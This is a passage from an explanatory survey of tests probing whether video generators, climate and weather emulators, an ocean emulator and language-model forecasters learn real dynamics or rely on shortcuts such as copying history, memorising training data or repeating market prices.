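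The seeds set the random noise from which a video starts. Given history, five models passed at both 45° and 60° with every seed, with median scores of 0.60 to 1.32. With each seed, 16 to 20 of their 20 releases had a period closer to the true one than to the period of a pendulum whose period never changes.

From a single frame, Wan did this in 11 to 18 of its 20 releases, depending on the seed, and the other models did it in at most 4. Some lamps didn't swing far enough, some kept a constant period, and some swung faster when they should have slowed down. Hunyuan's and Helios's lamps hung motionless at 60° in all 40 releases.

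The ordinary test did not reveal this. Hunyuan had the second-smallest error on the unseen cases, and it even scored better than Wan on one standard measure of appearance.

### Testing for copying and other shortcuts

Two seconds is about one full swing, so a model could pass the warm start by copying the period of the swing it was shown. To check this, the researchers replaced the true history with a false one that ended in the same frame but had the period of a small swing. Copying would have lowered η to about 0, but η fell by only 0.02 to 0.20, and the difference faded within six seconds. The models therefore set the period mainly from the lamp's state at release.

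The models may also be replaying training videos that resemble the test case. The researchers took 24 unseen cases and, six seconds in, halved the shaking, switched it to different shaking, or stopped it, producing 63 altered versions. Each version matched the original up to the edit, so a model that ignored the shaking would have continued as if nothing had changed. The lamp responded accurately in 60 of the 63 versions for Wan, 27 for SANA, and 53 to 63 for the other four models.

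The models also received the lamp's length as a number, from which the period could be calculated. Li and colleagues supplied the same length, 1.134 metres, in every case, while the true lengths ranged from 0.70 to 1.76 metres. The lengths that best fitted the generated swings still correlated with the true lengths at 0.90 to 0.99, so the models had used the length shown in the image. With a wrong length, solving the equation of motion directly gave an error of 175 to 214 mm, compared with 38 to 39 mm for Wan. When two or three lamps hung side by side, each swung at its own period.

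The results of the last control are the hardest to reconcile with ordinary scores. The researchers trained two smaller networks on the same videos without a pretrained video generator. Their validation errors were about half of Wan's, and both passed the period test when given two seconds of history. But from a single frame at 45° or 60°, neither could keep the lamp's shape intact. When shown three lamps, both merged them into one in the middle of the picture, where the lamp was in every training video.

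So the 5,206 videos are enough to teach a network the longer period when it has a history. Pretraining on ordinary video seems to matter for handling pictures unlike those in the lamp videos, but it isn't sufficient, because five of the six pretrained models also failed from a single frame.

### Passing the state from window to window

Even with a correct rule and a correct first frame, a model can generate an incorrect video, because the state must pass from each window to the next and can do so only through the picture. Li and colleagues tested this step by changing the history in the middle of a rollout.

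- **True history:** replacing a model's own last two seconds with the true ones removed 61% to 76% of its sideways error in the next window. Most of the error in the rollouts was therefore inherited.
- **Frozen history:** repeating the last true frame for two seconds made every model's error about ten times as large. The picture still showed the right pose, but no motion.
- **Delayed history:** true frames that were two frames late, or a twelfth of a second, were already worse than the model's own output for five of the six models.
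- **Cleaned history:** redrawing a model's own swing as sharp, clean frames barely changed its error, so blurry pictures were not the problem.

A model with correct physics would also make larger errors after a frozen history. A lamp frozen as it swings through the vertical at full speed looks like a lamp hanging at rest, and a model that relies on the frames will predict that it stays there. The test shows that the models use the motion in their history, just as the false speeds showed that the driving planner VAD uses its speed reading.

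The rollouts also lost energy at the joins between windows. When a model kept fewer than 48 new frames per window, it made more joins and the swings died down faster. For Wan, the damping roughly doubled at worst, although the lamp still passed the period test.

The researchers also trained Wan on videos of a rocking block, which tips, falls back and loses speed each time it hits the floor. In the generated videos, the loss of speed at an impact was at most 0.31 times the true loss, and giving the model true history did not raise it to even half. The model's compressed video format preserves the loss of speed, so the model itself seems not to have learned it. A faulty rule is the better explanation here, unlike with the lamps.

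### Was the starting state the problem?

Li and colleagues conclude that a wrong video "need not mean a missing law" because the model may have started from the wrong state. This is a natural interpretation of Hunyuan's results. The model leaves a lamp hanging still at 60° when given one frame, but makes it swing correctly when given two seconds of history. However, the history supplies more than the state, so the experiment leaves several explanations open.

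The missing velocity can't be the whole explanation. A single frame doesn't show velocity at 10° or 20° either, yet each of the six models made the lamp swing from those angles in at least 78 of 80 releases. The lamp also began at rest in every training video, so a model could have learned that it starts with zero velocity, in which case one frame is enough to determine its full state.

The 20° and 60° starts differ in how familiar the pose is. In training, a single frame always showed a lamp at rest near the vertical. Lamps at large angles appeared only in later windows, where the model had a history. The cold start at 60° therefore removes the motion and also combines a single frame with a large angle, which never happened in training. The researchers acknowledge that the pose is new, and count recognising a resting state in it as part of inferring the state. A simpler description is that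 the models had never been trained to start there. Training them on releases from many angles, but not 60°, would help to separate a failure to infer the state from a lack of training on such starts.

Hunyuan may also tend to produce still pictures more generally. After its training on the lamps, it turned most of the moving videos in a general image-to-video benchmark into still ones. *FlashI2V* (2025) describes a known fault of image-to-video models, *conditional image leakage*, in which a model relies too heavily on the input image instead of using it as a guide, and the result resembles persistence. Li and colleagues did not test whether this fault causes the frozen lamps.

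Once a lamp has frozen, it probably stays frozen for the rest of the rollout, because the second window receives two seconds of a motionless lamp as its history, and the frozen-history test shows that the models rely strongly on such frames. One error in the first two seconds can therefore look like 12 seconds without gravity.

A wrong start less easily explains the lamps that did swing from a large angle but kept a constant period. From the second window on, the model has its own two-second history of a large swing, the kind of history it needed to pass the warm start. If it applied one rule to every state, the period should then have lengthened. Its own history may have been too inaccurate, or what it learned may work only for swings that resemble true ones. The warm start shows that five models can produce the longer period, but not that they use the same rule whenever they generate a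 swing.

### One frame against several in video benchmarks

Other researchers have given general video models either one frame or several, without first training them on the test system. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark of 66 filmed experiments. A model receives a description and either the first three seconds of a film or only the last frame of those three seconds, then generates the next five seconds. The score measures how closely the generated motion matches the real motion in location, timing and amount. A score of 100 means the match is as close as that between two real films of the same experiment.

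In one experiment, the frame shows the first domino tipping but not yet touching the second. It doesn't show how fast the domino is falling. The researchers therefore expected models given several frames to do better, and those models did.

*MAGI-1* (2025) reports a much larger difference for its own model. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) makes a similar comparison on simulated scenes such as falling objects, dominoes and seesaws, measuring how much each generated object overlaps with the true one.

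| Model | Measure | One frame | Several frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lumiere | Physics-IQ score | 19.0 | 23.0 |
| VideoPoet | Physics-IQ score | 20.3 | 29.5 |
| MAGI-1 | Physics-IQ score | 30.2 | 56.0 |
| Cosmos, 7 billion parameters | Overlap (1 is perfect) | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Cosmos, 14 billion parameters | Overlap (1 is perfect) | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Cosmos, 4 billion parameters | Overlap (1 is perfect) | 0.39 | 0.48 |

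*MAGI-1* attributes its model's lead to generating video in chronological order, which is supposed to encourage causal reasoning. The table suggests that history matters more than this generation order. With one frame, the model scored 6.6 points higher than the best competitor, Kling 1.6, while extra frames raised its score by 25.8 points. Most of that gain came from a short stretch of history, as one would expect if the model mainly needed the velocity.

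The gap also persists when the model improves in other ways. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) ran MAGI-1 again and got scores of 29.8 and 55.2. *Improving the Physics of Video Generation with VJEPA-2 Reward Signal* (2025) used a second model to steer MAGI-1 and choose among its videos, which raised both scores by between six and seven points, to 36.9 and 62.6.

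Some of the gain is unrelated to physics. The smallest Cosmos model made objects appear from nowhere in 15% of its videos when starting from one frame, but in only 1% when starting from nine. The overlap scores may also overstate the benefit of the longer history. The Cosmos report says that the given frames were excluded from the pixel scores, but doesn't say this about the overlap scores. If the overlap scores included them, 9 of the 33 frames would match almost automatically, and the 7-billion-parameter model's real improvement would be from about 0.31 to 0.44.

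Physics-IQ has a related problem with its text prompts. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos. Some left out information needed to predict the outcome, and others did not distinguish what had already happened from what was about to happen. A model given three seconds of video can often see what has already happened, so these faults probably do more harm to models given only one frame.

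### Scoring the law instead of the path

A model that has to guess a ball's speed will rarely match the filmed path, even if its ball falls perfectly. Tragoudaras, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems*, avoided this by checking whether a generated path obeys the equation of motion and keeps quantities such as energy constant, so any starting speed is acceptable. They also compared pairs of real films of the same kind of event with slightly different starts. For thrown objects, one of Physics-IQ's overlap measures was only 0.010, although both films were physically correct.

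On their score, where real videos come close to 1, models given several frames reached 0.59 and models given one frame reached 0.50. This gap is much smaller than MAGI-1's on Physics-IQ. The comparison is rough because the models and scales differ, but it fits the idea that much of the benefit of history on Physics-IQ comes from knowing the starting speed. Even with several frames, most of the problem remains unsolved. Models given both the first and last frames scored 0.66, but the last frame showed them the outcome.

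### Models that stay still despite a history

Giving a video model more frames doesn't always help it set an object in motion. For *Foresight at the Event Boundary*, Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues (2026) filmed objects being dropped and stopped each clip at the moment of release. Runway and Veo received only that last frame, and the object fell in 46 of the 48 videos they generated. Cosmos-Predict-2.5 and a small version of MAGI-1 received up to half a second of footage. The object was never released in the videos from Cosmos-Predict-2.5 and was released once in those from MAGI-1.

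Up to the moment of release, the object is held in place, so a model that extends recent motion will keep it there, just as the copycat driver stays stopped at the traffic light. Extending recent motion can't be the only cause of the freezing, because the same two models also froze most objects in clips that ended at the moment of impact, just after a fall. The models also received different inputs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of history.

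Runway and Veo also did less well than their success rates suggest, because their objects typically hung in the air for 1.7 and 0.9 seconds, respectively, before falling. Counting only the first second reduces Runway's rate from 96% to 23%. When 15 participants saw only the last frame and a description, on average 61% correctly named what the object did first after a release.

### When the frame contains the answer

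Missing velocity doesn't matter when the outcome depends on position, such as whether a box is just short of or just past the point where it tips off a table. In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) made 300 pairs of nearly identical pictures of such scenes with opposite outcomes. A model had to get both pictures in a pair right, so guessing would score 25%. The best of 11 video models scored 18.3%, and Wan 2.2, which Li and colleagues adapted, scored 14.0%. The models usually generated the same outcome for both pictures.

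The picture contained the needed information, since a language model that measured it with its own code got 93.3% of the real-world pairs right. Adding a physics simulator changed only 4 of 761 predictions, so measuring the picture was the hard part. Luo and colleagues conclude that video models fail mainly at reading the state of the scene.

As further evidence, they told the video models the outcome in the prompt, and the best score rose to 73.7%, so the models can often draw the right ending. But a model that is told the outcome doesn't need to read the state or apply the rule, so the improvement doesn't show which of the two it had failed to do. Li and colleagues' warm start separates them better, because it supplies the state and leaves the model to work out what follows.

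Activations in a smaller Wan 2.2 model give some evidence of a problem with the state. In *RigidBench*, Jain and Wu (2026) could read an object's position from these activations with a linear probe, but could read the object's velocity only weakly. However, they averaged the activations for one short time slot, and the model may represent velocity as a difference between slots.

### Generated motion without a lasting state

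Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Without State*, report less favourable results for general video models. They gave nine models a picture of a ball on a track and varied only the shape of the track. A ball that starts from rest doesn't have enough energy to roll over a barrier higher than its starting point. In the generated videos, the ball crossed 43 of 49 such barriers.

The ball sped up going downhill and slowed down going uphill, but its speed depended only on the slope over the last 0.07 to 0.74 seconds, when it should have depended on the total drop since the start. The starting state was easy to read in these pictures, so the model failed later, by not carrying the ball's energy forward.

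The models also stretched events to fit the length of the video. The same scene implied gravity 5.6 to 7.3 times as strong in a three-second clip as in an eight-second one. If the event always filled the clip, the ratio would be (8/3)², or about 7.1.

Wan 2.2 crossed the fewest barriers, two of six, and was also the most accurate of the six models trained on lamps. Training on lamps probably accounts for most of the difference between the two studies. The lamp models learned to continue a swing by training on thousands of videos of a single kind of system, with two seconds of true history in most windows. The models in *Motion Without State* had no comparable training on balls and tracks.

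## Climate emulators driven only by sea-surface conditions

A climate emulator is a learned model that imitates the atmosphere over years or decades. Most emulators advance in steps of a few hours, so a 40-year simulation is one very long rollout. The atmosphere is chaotic, so within a few weeks the simulated weather no longer resembles the real weather on the same dates, however accurate the starting state was. From then on, only the forcing, usually the observed sea-surface temperature and sea-ice extent, ties the simulation to the real world.

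A decades-long simulation is a kind of cold-start test, because the starting weather the emulator receives soon becomes useless. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* that the goal is to estimate how the statistics of weather change, rather than to predict the weather on a particular day. Researchers therefore score averages, trends and recurring patterns.

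The sea-surface record already contains part of the warming that the emulator is tested on, because sea covers about 70% of the planet and the air just above it stays close to the temperature of the water. Warming over land is a better test because the emulator has to predict how a warmer sea affects the land.

### The AIMIP protocol

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) describes a common test for these emulators, the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP). Developers train their emulators on data from 1979 to 2014 in ERA5, a *reanalysis*, or reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Each emulator then simulates October 1978 to December 2024 five times, with 2015 to 2024 as the test period. The only inputs that change over time are sea-surface temperature, sea ice and the seasonal cycle of sunlight.

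The protocol leaves out carbon dioxide because an emulator could infer the date from the gas's steadily rising concentration and learn when particular events happened, such as major El Niños (spells of unusual warmth in the tropical Pacific).

Six groups submitted eight emulators. Google's NeuralGCM is a hybrid that solves the equations of air motion and uses a neural network for processes too small for its grid. NVIDIA's cBottle uses the sea-surface temperature and the date to generate each snapshot of the atmosphere independently, so it carries no state from one moment to the next.

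### Land warming

Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, evaluated the results that November. In the reanalysis, land warmed by 0.96 K from 1981 to 2014. The middle 90% of the emulator runs ranged from −0.28 to 1.18 K, compared with 0.63 to 1.06 K for physics-based models. The negative end comes from one emulator, the University of Maryland's MD-1.5. Without it, the emulators' range is 0.26 to 1.24 K, still more than twice as wide as that of the physics-based models.

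Henn and colleagues also asked for simulations with the whole sea surface 4 K warmer. Nobody knows exactly how the climate would respond, but land should warm more than the sea, as it does across physics-based models.

| Emulator | Land warming, 1981–2014 | Land response to a sea 4 K warmer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NeuralGCM | Close to the reanalysis | Warms more than the sea |
| DLESyM | Too weak | Warms more than the sea |
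| ArchesWeather, two versions | About right or too strong, with sudden jumps | Warms, but no more than the sea |
| cBottle | About right | Cools |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Very weak | Cools |
| MD-1.5 | Slight cooling | Cools |

The three emulators that cooled the land in this experiment also had the largest cold bias over land in the test period, at 0.85 to 1.1 K. For cBottle, this was a sudden change from the training years, when its average error was only 0.04 K.

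DLESyM's good response to the warmer sea is less impressive than it looks, because its input already contained warmer land. The model fills the gaps in its sea-temperature map by interpolating across the continents, and the experiment warmed these filled values by 4 K as well. Henn and colleagues note that gap-filling methods don't explain all the differences between emulators.

An emulator that receives only sea-surface conditions should show less land warming than the reanalysis. Baxter and colleagues compared two sets of physics-based simulations, one with all the historical forcings and one in which only the sea surface and sea ice changed. Land warmed by an average of 0.90 K in the first set and 0.60 K in the second. A model with correct physics and AIMIP's inputs should therefore show about 0.60 K. An emulator that shows 0.96 K matches the reanalysis, but it has probably attributed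 some of the warming to the wrong cause.

### Omitted-variable bias

Suppose that land warming L depends on the warming of the sea, S, and on everything else that has changed, C, which includes carbon dioxide, ozone and aerosols:

L = a·S + b·C

If C rose in step with S throughout the training years, so that C = c·S, an emulator that receives only S can fit the record perfectly with

L = (a + b·c)·S

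The emulator's estimate of the sea's influence then includes the effect of C as well, an error statisticians call *omitted-variable bias*. With the figures from the physics-based models, a·S is 0.60 K and b·c·S is 0.30 K, so the estimate is 50% too high. The emulator's predictions stay accurate as long as S and C rise together, as they do throughout AIMIP's training and test periods.

The stratosphere, the layer above the weather, provides clearer evidence of the bias. It has cooled over recent decades because of rising carbon dioxide and the loss of ozone. Most of the AIMIP emulators reproduced a cooling although they received neither carbon dioxide nor ozone as input. In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) ran a physics-based model, SHiELD, with the observed sea warming but fixed carbon dioxide, and the stratosphere stayed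 at about its 1979 temperature. The emulators seem to have learned that a warmer sea means a colder stratosphere, a correlation that holds in the historical record but is not causal.

### Holding carbon dioxide fixed

Supplying carbon dioxide as an input doesn't solve the problem. If C always equals c·S, an emulator that receives both fits the record equally well with any weights a′ and b′ for which a′ + b′·c = a + b·c. These include a′ = 0, which gives the sea no influence.

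ACE2-ERA5, an emulator from the Allen Institute for AI that was not an AIMIP entry, comes close to this extreme. It takes the carbon dioxide concentration and sea-surface conditions as inputs, and it reproduces the warming over land. Baxter and colleagues ran it 37 times with the real rise in carbon dioxide and 37 times with the concentration fixed at its average over the training years. With carbon dioxide fixed, the land warming and nearly all the warming of the air above the tropics disappeared. The physics-based models kept about two thirds of their land warming when only the sea surface and sea ice changed.

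The result has the same limit as the false-speed test of the driving planner VAD, because the training data included no cases of a warming sea with constant carbon dioxide.

The same emulator divided the trend in one wind pattern, a chain of summer wind changes over the North Atlantic and Europe, among its causes much as physics-based models do. With carbon dioxide fixed, ACE2-ERA5 kept 68% of the trend in one measure of the pattern's strength and 31% in another. The physics-based models kept 69% and 31% without the other forcings. However, both kinds of model made the pattern much too weak, even though the emulators' training data included the full trend.

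ACE2.1-ERA5, the version of the Allen Institute's emulator retrained for AIMIP without the carbon dioxide input, barely warmed the land. Removing that input therefore did not make the emulator learn the effect of the sea. The training method may be part of the reason. A warming of 0.96 K over 34 years is about 0.00002 K per six-hour step, while land temperatures vary by several kelvin from day to day, so missing the trend barely worsens a training score based on short forecasts.

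### A wind cycle that stops with the training data

The winds in the stratosphere above the equator reverse direction in a cycle of about 28 months, called the quasi-biennial oscillation. Waves rising from below, rather than sea-surface temperature, drive this cycle. A correct emulator would produce cycles of about the right length, but after a decade or two its reversals need not happen in the same months as the real ones.

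cBottle's winds had a correlation of 0.98 with the real cycle from 1980 to 2014, but −0.1 from 2015 to 2024. The first figure is suspicious on its own, because a model with no memory of earlier winds cannot carry a 28-month cycle forward. Baxter and colleagues conclude that cBottle had memorised the record and used the pattern of sea-surface temperatures to look up the stored winds of the matching training month.

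cBottle may not have memorised everything it produces. After removing the long-term trend, its yearly land temperatures had a correlation of 0.78 with the reanalysis in the training years and 0.87 in the test years. The sea surface largely determines how land temperature varies from year to year, so a relationship learned in training could carry over to the test years.

None of the other emulators reproduced the cycle. Baxter, Pahlavan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Atmospheric Circulation Variability in an AI Emulator*, had found the same failure in ACE2-ERA5 and an earlier NeuralGCM, although both models reproduced tropical waves and other processes that take days to weeks. They suggest that training doesn't correct the failure because a 28-month cycle contributes too little to the error over a few hours or days. Coarse vertical resolution may also be a cause, and many physics-based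 models also fail to reproduce the cycle.

The NeuralGCM runs are also an exception to the rule that the effect of the starting weather fades. Each of the 37 runs settled into mostly easterly or mostly westerly winds in the stratosphere, often depending on the wind direction at the start. Most stayed that way for four decades, but two switched abruptly, in 2011 and 2015.

### Separating the sea from carbon dioxide

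Because Clark and colleagues were emulating SHiELD, they could separate the two causes by creating training data in which sea-surface conditions and carbon dioxide varied independently. An earlier emulator, ACE2-SHiELD, had the same fault as ACE2-ERA5. When carbon dioxide was fixed at its 1979 level, the emulator's global temperature rose by only about 0.3 K between 1980 and 2020.

They ran nine new five-year SHiELD simulations in which the sea warmed by 1 K a year. Every 30 days, they multiplied a central carbon dioxide concentration X₀ by a random factor:

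X = 2ⁿ · X₀, with n drawn evenly between −2 and 2

The concentration therefore jumped between a quarter of X₀ and four times X₀, regardless of sea-surface conditions. X₀ was one, two or four times a recent level.

An emulator trained partly on these data reproduced SHiELD's warming when carbon dioxide was fixed and the sea was 4 K warmer. Its typical error in the temperature response was 0.22 K, whereas ACE2-SHiELD had cooled the land. It also reproduced the timing of the response when carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled. An earlier emulator had shifted almost immediately to the climate expected at four times the carbon dioxide, even though the ocean was still cold.

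A control version trained on the same number of years, but without the random carbon dioxide, did reasonably well when carbon dioxide was fixed but worse in the more extreme tests. The new combinations therefore helped, not just the amount of data. The new emulator still has faults. In one of four 1,000-year runs, the stratosphere lost almost all its water in year 506, and the global temperature then rose by 1.6 K in about eight years.

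This remedy isn't available for emulators trained only on a reanalysis, because the real climate has only one history. Beucler and colleagues propose two minimum requirements for AI in climate modelling. Researchers must be able to vary each external cause separately and must test models on conditions outside the training data. AIMIP's standard runs meet neither requirement, although its warmer-sea runs are a step towards the second.

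### Weather models started from artificial states

Some weather models have learned more of the atmosphere's dynamics than the trend tests suggest. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested Huawei's Pangu-Weather with starting states that have never occurred. The model needs only the current state of the atmosphere, so it had no earlier states to extrapolate from.

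They started from the average state for a season, x̄, which is smoother than the weather of any real day. The model would normally turn it into something else, so they subtracted that change at every step:

x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

Here N is Pangu-Weather and f is an optional forcing, such as steady heating. Without a disturbance, the atmosphere stays exactly at x̄, so any change after a disturbance is added must be the model's response to it.

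- **Heating the tropics:** warming the air over a tropical region by 0.1 K a day produced the expected wind pattern nearby and waves that spread towards both poles over 20 days.
- **A dip in the jet stream:** a disturbance over the western Pacific developed into storms with fronts, and smaller storms formed behind them. In summer conditions, storms developed much more weakly.
- **Low pressure without wind:** the researchers lowered the height of one pressure level by up to 100 metres and left everything else unchanged. Air began to flow towards the low, reaching about 5 m/s after an hour and 10 m/s after three. It turned clockwise as it sped up, as the Earth's rotation requires in the northern hemisphere, and by the sixth hour it was blowing nearly around the low.
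- **The seed of a hurricane:** weak low-pressure systems over the Atlantic grew into hurricanes only if they started at least about 5 hectopascals below normal. When the researchers removed all the water vapour, a strong one decayed.

The effects of each local disturbance spread at realistic speeds. Hakim and Masanam had expected each disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevented that.

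The test with low pressure and no wind is the strongest evidence. Pangu-Weather's training data contain many storms and hurricanes, which it could have learned as familiar sequences. Outside the tropics, however, wind and pressure are almost always close to balance, so the data contain few examples of air starting from rest beside a deep low. Still, the researchers compared the results only with theory and earlier studies, not with a physics-based model run from the same states. The tests therefore show that the responses are qualitatively realistic, but not how accurate they are.

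Newer models give mixed results when they start from unnatural states. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) tests models by adding random noise to the starting weather. SFNO and Microsoft's Aurora gradually removed the noise and continued with realistic weather. Pangu-Weather reduced the noise but ended up with unrealistic fields, while the noise severely disrupted forecasts from Google's GraphCast and the European model AIFS. With ten times as much noise, SFNO's error grew rapidly, but Aurora's still settled at a constant value.

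Removing noise is useful, but it is weaker evidence of learned physics than the turning wind, because a model may do it by pulling any input back towards familiar weather. Beucler and colleagues note that models trained on reanalyses can underestimate the butterfly effect, the growth of small differences.

In the real atmosphere, pressure at each height closely matches the weight of the air above, a relationship called hydrostatic balance. *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (2026) reports that GraphCast, GenCast, Aurora, AIFS and FuXi all drift away from this balance in long rollouts. Correcting the predicted states, without retraining, kept GraphCast, Aurora and AIFS close to the normal range. The corrections worked for about 20 months in GenCast and failed in FuXi. In the models that improved, much of the problem therefore came from errors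 accumulating in the state, as it did when the lamp models generated successive windows of video.

### The ocean under a different orbit

Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, tested an ocean emulator on the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago. Earth's orbit was slightly different then, so sunlight was distributed differently over the seasons. This changes the forcing without taking temperatures far outside the training range. At most 0.01% of the mid-Holocene values in any region lay outside that range, compared with up to 0.7% in a standard warming experiment.

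The emulator predicts temperature and salinity at many depths in one-month steps. Its inputs are its own previous state, sunlight, wind stress and the heat flowing into the sea, so it has to predict sea-surface temperature itself, unlike the emulators in AIMIP. Subel and Zanna trained it on about 290 years of a physics-based simulation with a pre-industrial climate. They then supplied the forcing from a mid-Holocene simulation by the same physics-based model and compared the changes.

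The heat flux contains some information about the sea temperatures that the emulator has to predict, because the physics-based model calculated the flux partly from those temperatures. To measure this effect, Subel and Zanna built two baselines with no state or memory. One is a linear formula that uses only the forcing directly above each point. The other is a network with the emulator's design that receives the global forcing and no other input. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and true patterns of change.

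| Change from pre-industrial to mid-Holocene | Emulator | Forcing-only network | Linear formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seasonal temperature range, upper 500 m of the Pacific | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Temperature variability, upper 200 m worldwide | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Structure of strong El Niños below the surface | 0.89 | 0.88 | −0.03 |
| Average temperature, upper 1,000 m of the tropical Pacific | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.36 |

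In the first two rows, the baselines fail, which is good evidence that the emulator uses its evolving state. In the last two, a network without any state does about as well or better, so the emulator's score alone is little evidence of learned dynamics. The emulator's response to the new forcing is generally closer to the right size than the baselines' responses, and it reaches deeper. It is still too weak, with about 62% of the true amplitude in the Pacific, and it misses the slow cooling of the deeper ocean.

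Subel and Zanna used a version of the emulator from early in training because later versions responded less well to the new climate. Error on ordinary test data did not predict which versions would respond best.

### Land that loses its memory of rain

The atmosphere's starting weather soon stops mattering, but the soil's starting moisture matters for longer. Rain soaks into the soil, and for weeks afterwards the water evaporates and cools the air, while air over dry soil heats up. Soil moisture is therefore part of the state, and a model is wrong if the effect of past rain fades too quickly in it.

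Zhang (2026), in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, compared three ACE2 emulators with the data they learned from. In summer, the autocorrelation of land temperature fell below 0.1 within 8 days in the emulators, compared with 11 days in the reanalysis and 12 in SHiELD. The emulators' large-scale weather patterns persisted about as long as they should, so they do not explain this loss of memory. CAM6, a physics-based model with a land surface and the same sea-surface temperatures, had no such loss in summer.

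Zhang then tested whether the emulators keep a memory of rain, using the correlation between evaporation today and rainfall 14 to 30 days earlier.

| Model or data set | Correlation in summer | Share of training data's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERA5 reanalysis | 0.043 | – |
| SHiELD | 0.078 | – |
| Three ACE2 emulators | – | 17% to 23% |
| NeuralGCM | – | 19% |

The correlations are weak even in the reanalysis, partly because they compare single days, but they still show that the memory is in soil moisture. When Zhang statistically removed the part of evaporation that soil moisture explains, 92% to 93% of the correlation in the training data disappeared. Removing the part that land surface temperature explains made no such difference.

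None of these emulators has a variable for soil moisture. They represent rain and the water leaving the soil, but not the water stored in it. A better rule for evaporation would not help much, because the model can't keep track of how much water remains from rain that fell three weeks ago.

NeuralGCM shows that the right amount of persistence can have the wrong cause. By one measure, its summer land temperatures kept about 97% of the reanalysis's memory, compared with 54% for ACE2-ERA5. But like ACE2-ERA5, NeuralGCM has no soil moisture and lost the memory of rain. Zhang suggests that its persistence may come from the air a little above the ground instead. If so, a dry spring would not make NeuralGCM's summer hotter, even though its temperatures would pass an ordinary autocorrelation test.

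## Language models that forecast events without the market price

A language model can estimate the probability of a future event, such as a government falling by June. The event happens at most once, so unlike a model forecasting a river's flow, the language model has no earlier value to copy. But people may already be betting on the event in a *prediction market*, where they trade contracts that pay, say, one dollar if it happens. A price of 70 cents then implies a probability of about 70%, and a model that receives this price can repeat it as its forecast.

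Withholding the market price is close to a cold-start test, because a model given the price can score well by repeating it. The price is not strictly history, though, since it reflects what other forecasters believe rather than what the predicted system has done.

Researchers test such forecasts in two ways. In a live test, the models forecast events that have not happened yet, and researchers wait for the outcomes. In a *backtest*, researchers use questions with known answers and try to hide everything published after a chosen date from the models.

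### The Brier score

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that doesn't. It scores 0.04 and 0.09, or 0.065 on average. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

If an event's true probability is q, the average score for a forecast p is

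(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The best forecast is therefore p = q, but a forecaster who correctly says 70% still scores 0.21 on average. If a share b of the events happen, always forecasting b scores b(1 − b) and requires no knowledge of the individual questions. If one event in eight happens, that score is 0.109. Dividing the Brier score by b(1 − b) and subtracting the result from 1 gives R².

### ForecastBench and its freeze values

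*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a live benchmark with a new set of 1,000 questions every two weeks. *Market questions* come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. *Dataset questions* come from data series such as share prices, temperatures and counts of protests. One example is whether a share will close higher in 30 days than on the day the forecast is due.

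Models can receive a *freeze value* with each question. This value is recorded when the question set is created, ten days before the forecasts are due. For a market question, it is the market price or the platform's crowd forecast. For a dataset question, it is a baseline value from the series, such as a chess player's current rating. A model cannot submit the rating as its forecast because a rating is not a probability.

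The value for a dataset question can also be out of date. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) gives the example of a question about whether the French town of Mont-de-Marsan would be warmer on later dates than on 26 October 2025. The freeze value was 14.4 °C, but the temperature on the 26th was 11.7 °C, so a model that used the freeze value as the threshold would have answered the wrong question.

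Copying the price of a market question works well because the price combines what many people know. The original scoring rules also favoured copying. Until a market question was settled, Karger and colleagues scored forecasts against the crowd's latest forecast, so copying the freeze value was a persistence forecast of a slowly changing series. If the price moved from 0.30 to 0.34, copying had a squared error of 0.0016, whereas a forecast of 0.30 has an average squared error of 0.21 against real outcomes even when 0.30 is the true probability. The benchmark also replaced missing answers to market questions with the crowd forecast, so a model that left them all blank would have scored the same as the crowd.

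### The first results

The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. The table shows Brier scores for the questions that people also answered. Superforecasters are people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments.

| Forecaster | Market questions | Dataset questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.074 | 0.118 |
| General public, median | 0.089 | 0.153 |
| GPT-4 Turbo with freeze values | 0.095 | 0.162 |
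| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with freeze values | 0.107 | 0.138 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet without freeze values | 0.133 | 0.138 |

Freeze values reduced Claude's score (lower is better) by a fifth on market questions and made no difference on dataset questions. Even with the price, Claude did worse than the price alone, which *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports scored 0.097. GPT-4 Turbo did about as well as the price alone. Seven of the eight model entries in the top ten had received freeze values, so the ranking was weak evidence of how well models could forecast without them.

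### Switching the price on and off

Alur and colleagues, of the investment firm Bridgewater, tested their own system on the same 76 market questions. In it, several copies of a language model search the news independently, and a supervising model searches again to settle their disagreements. Murphy's system also searches the web repeatedly, but it updates a probability and a written summary of the evidence after each step. Murphy backtested it on 200 settled market questions from late 2025.

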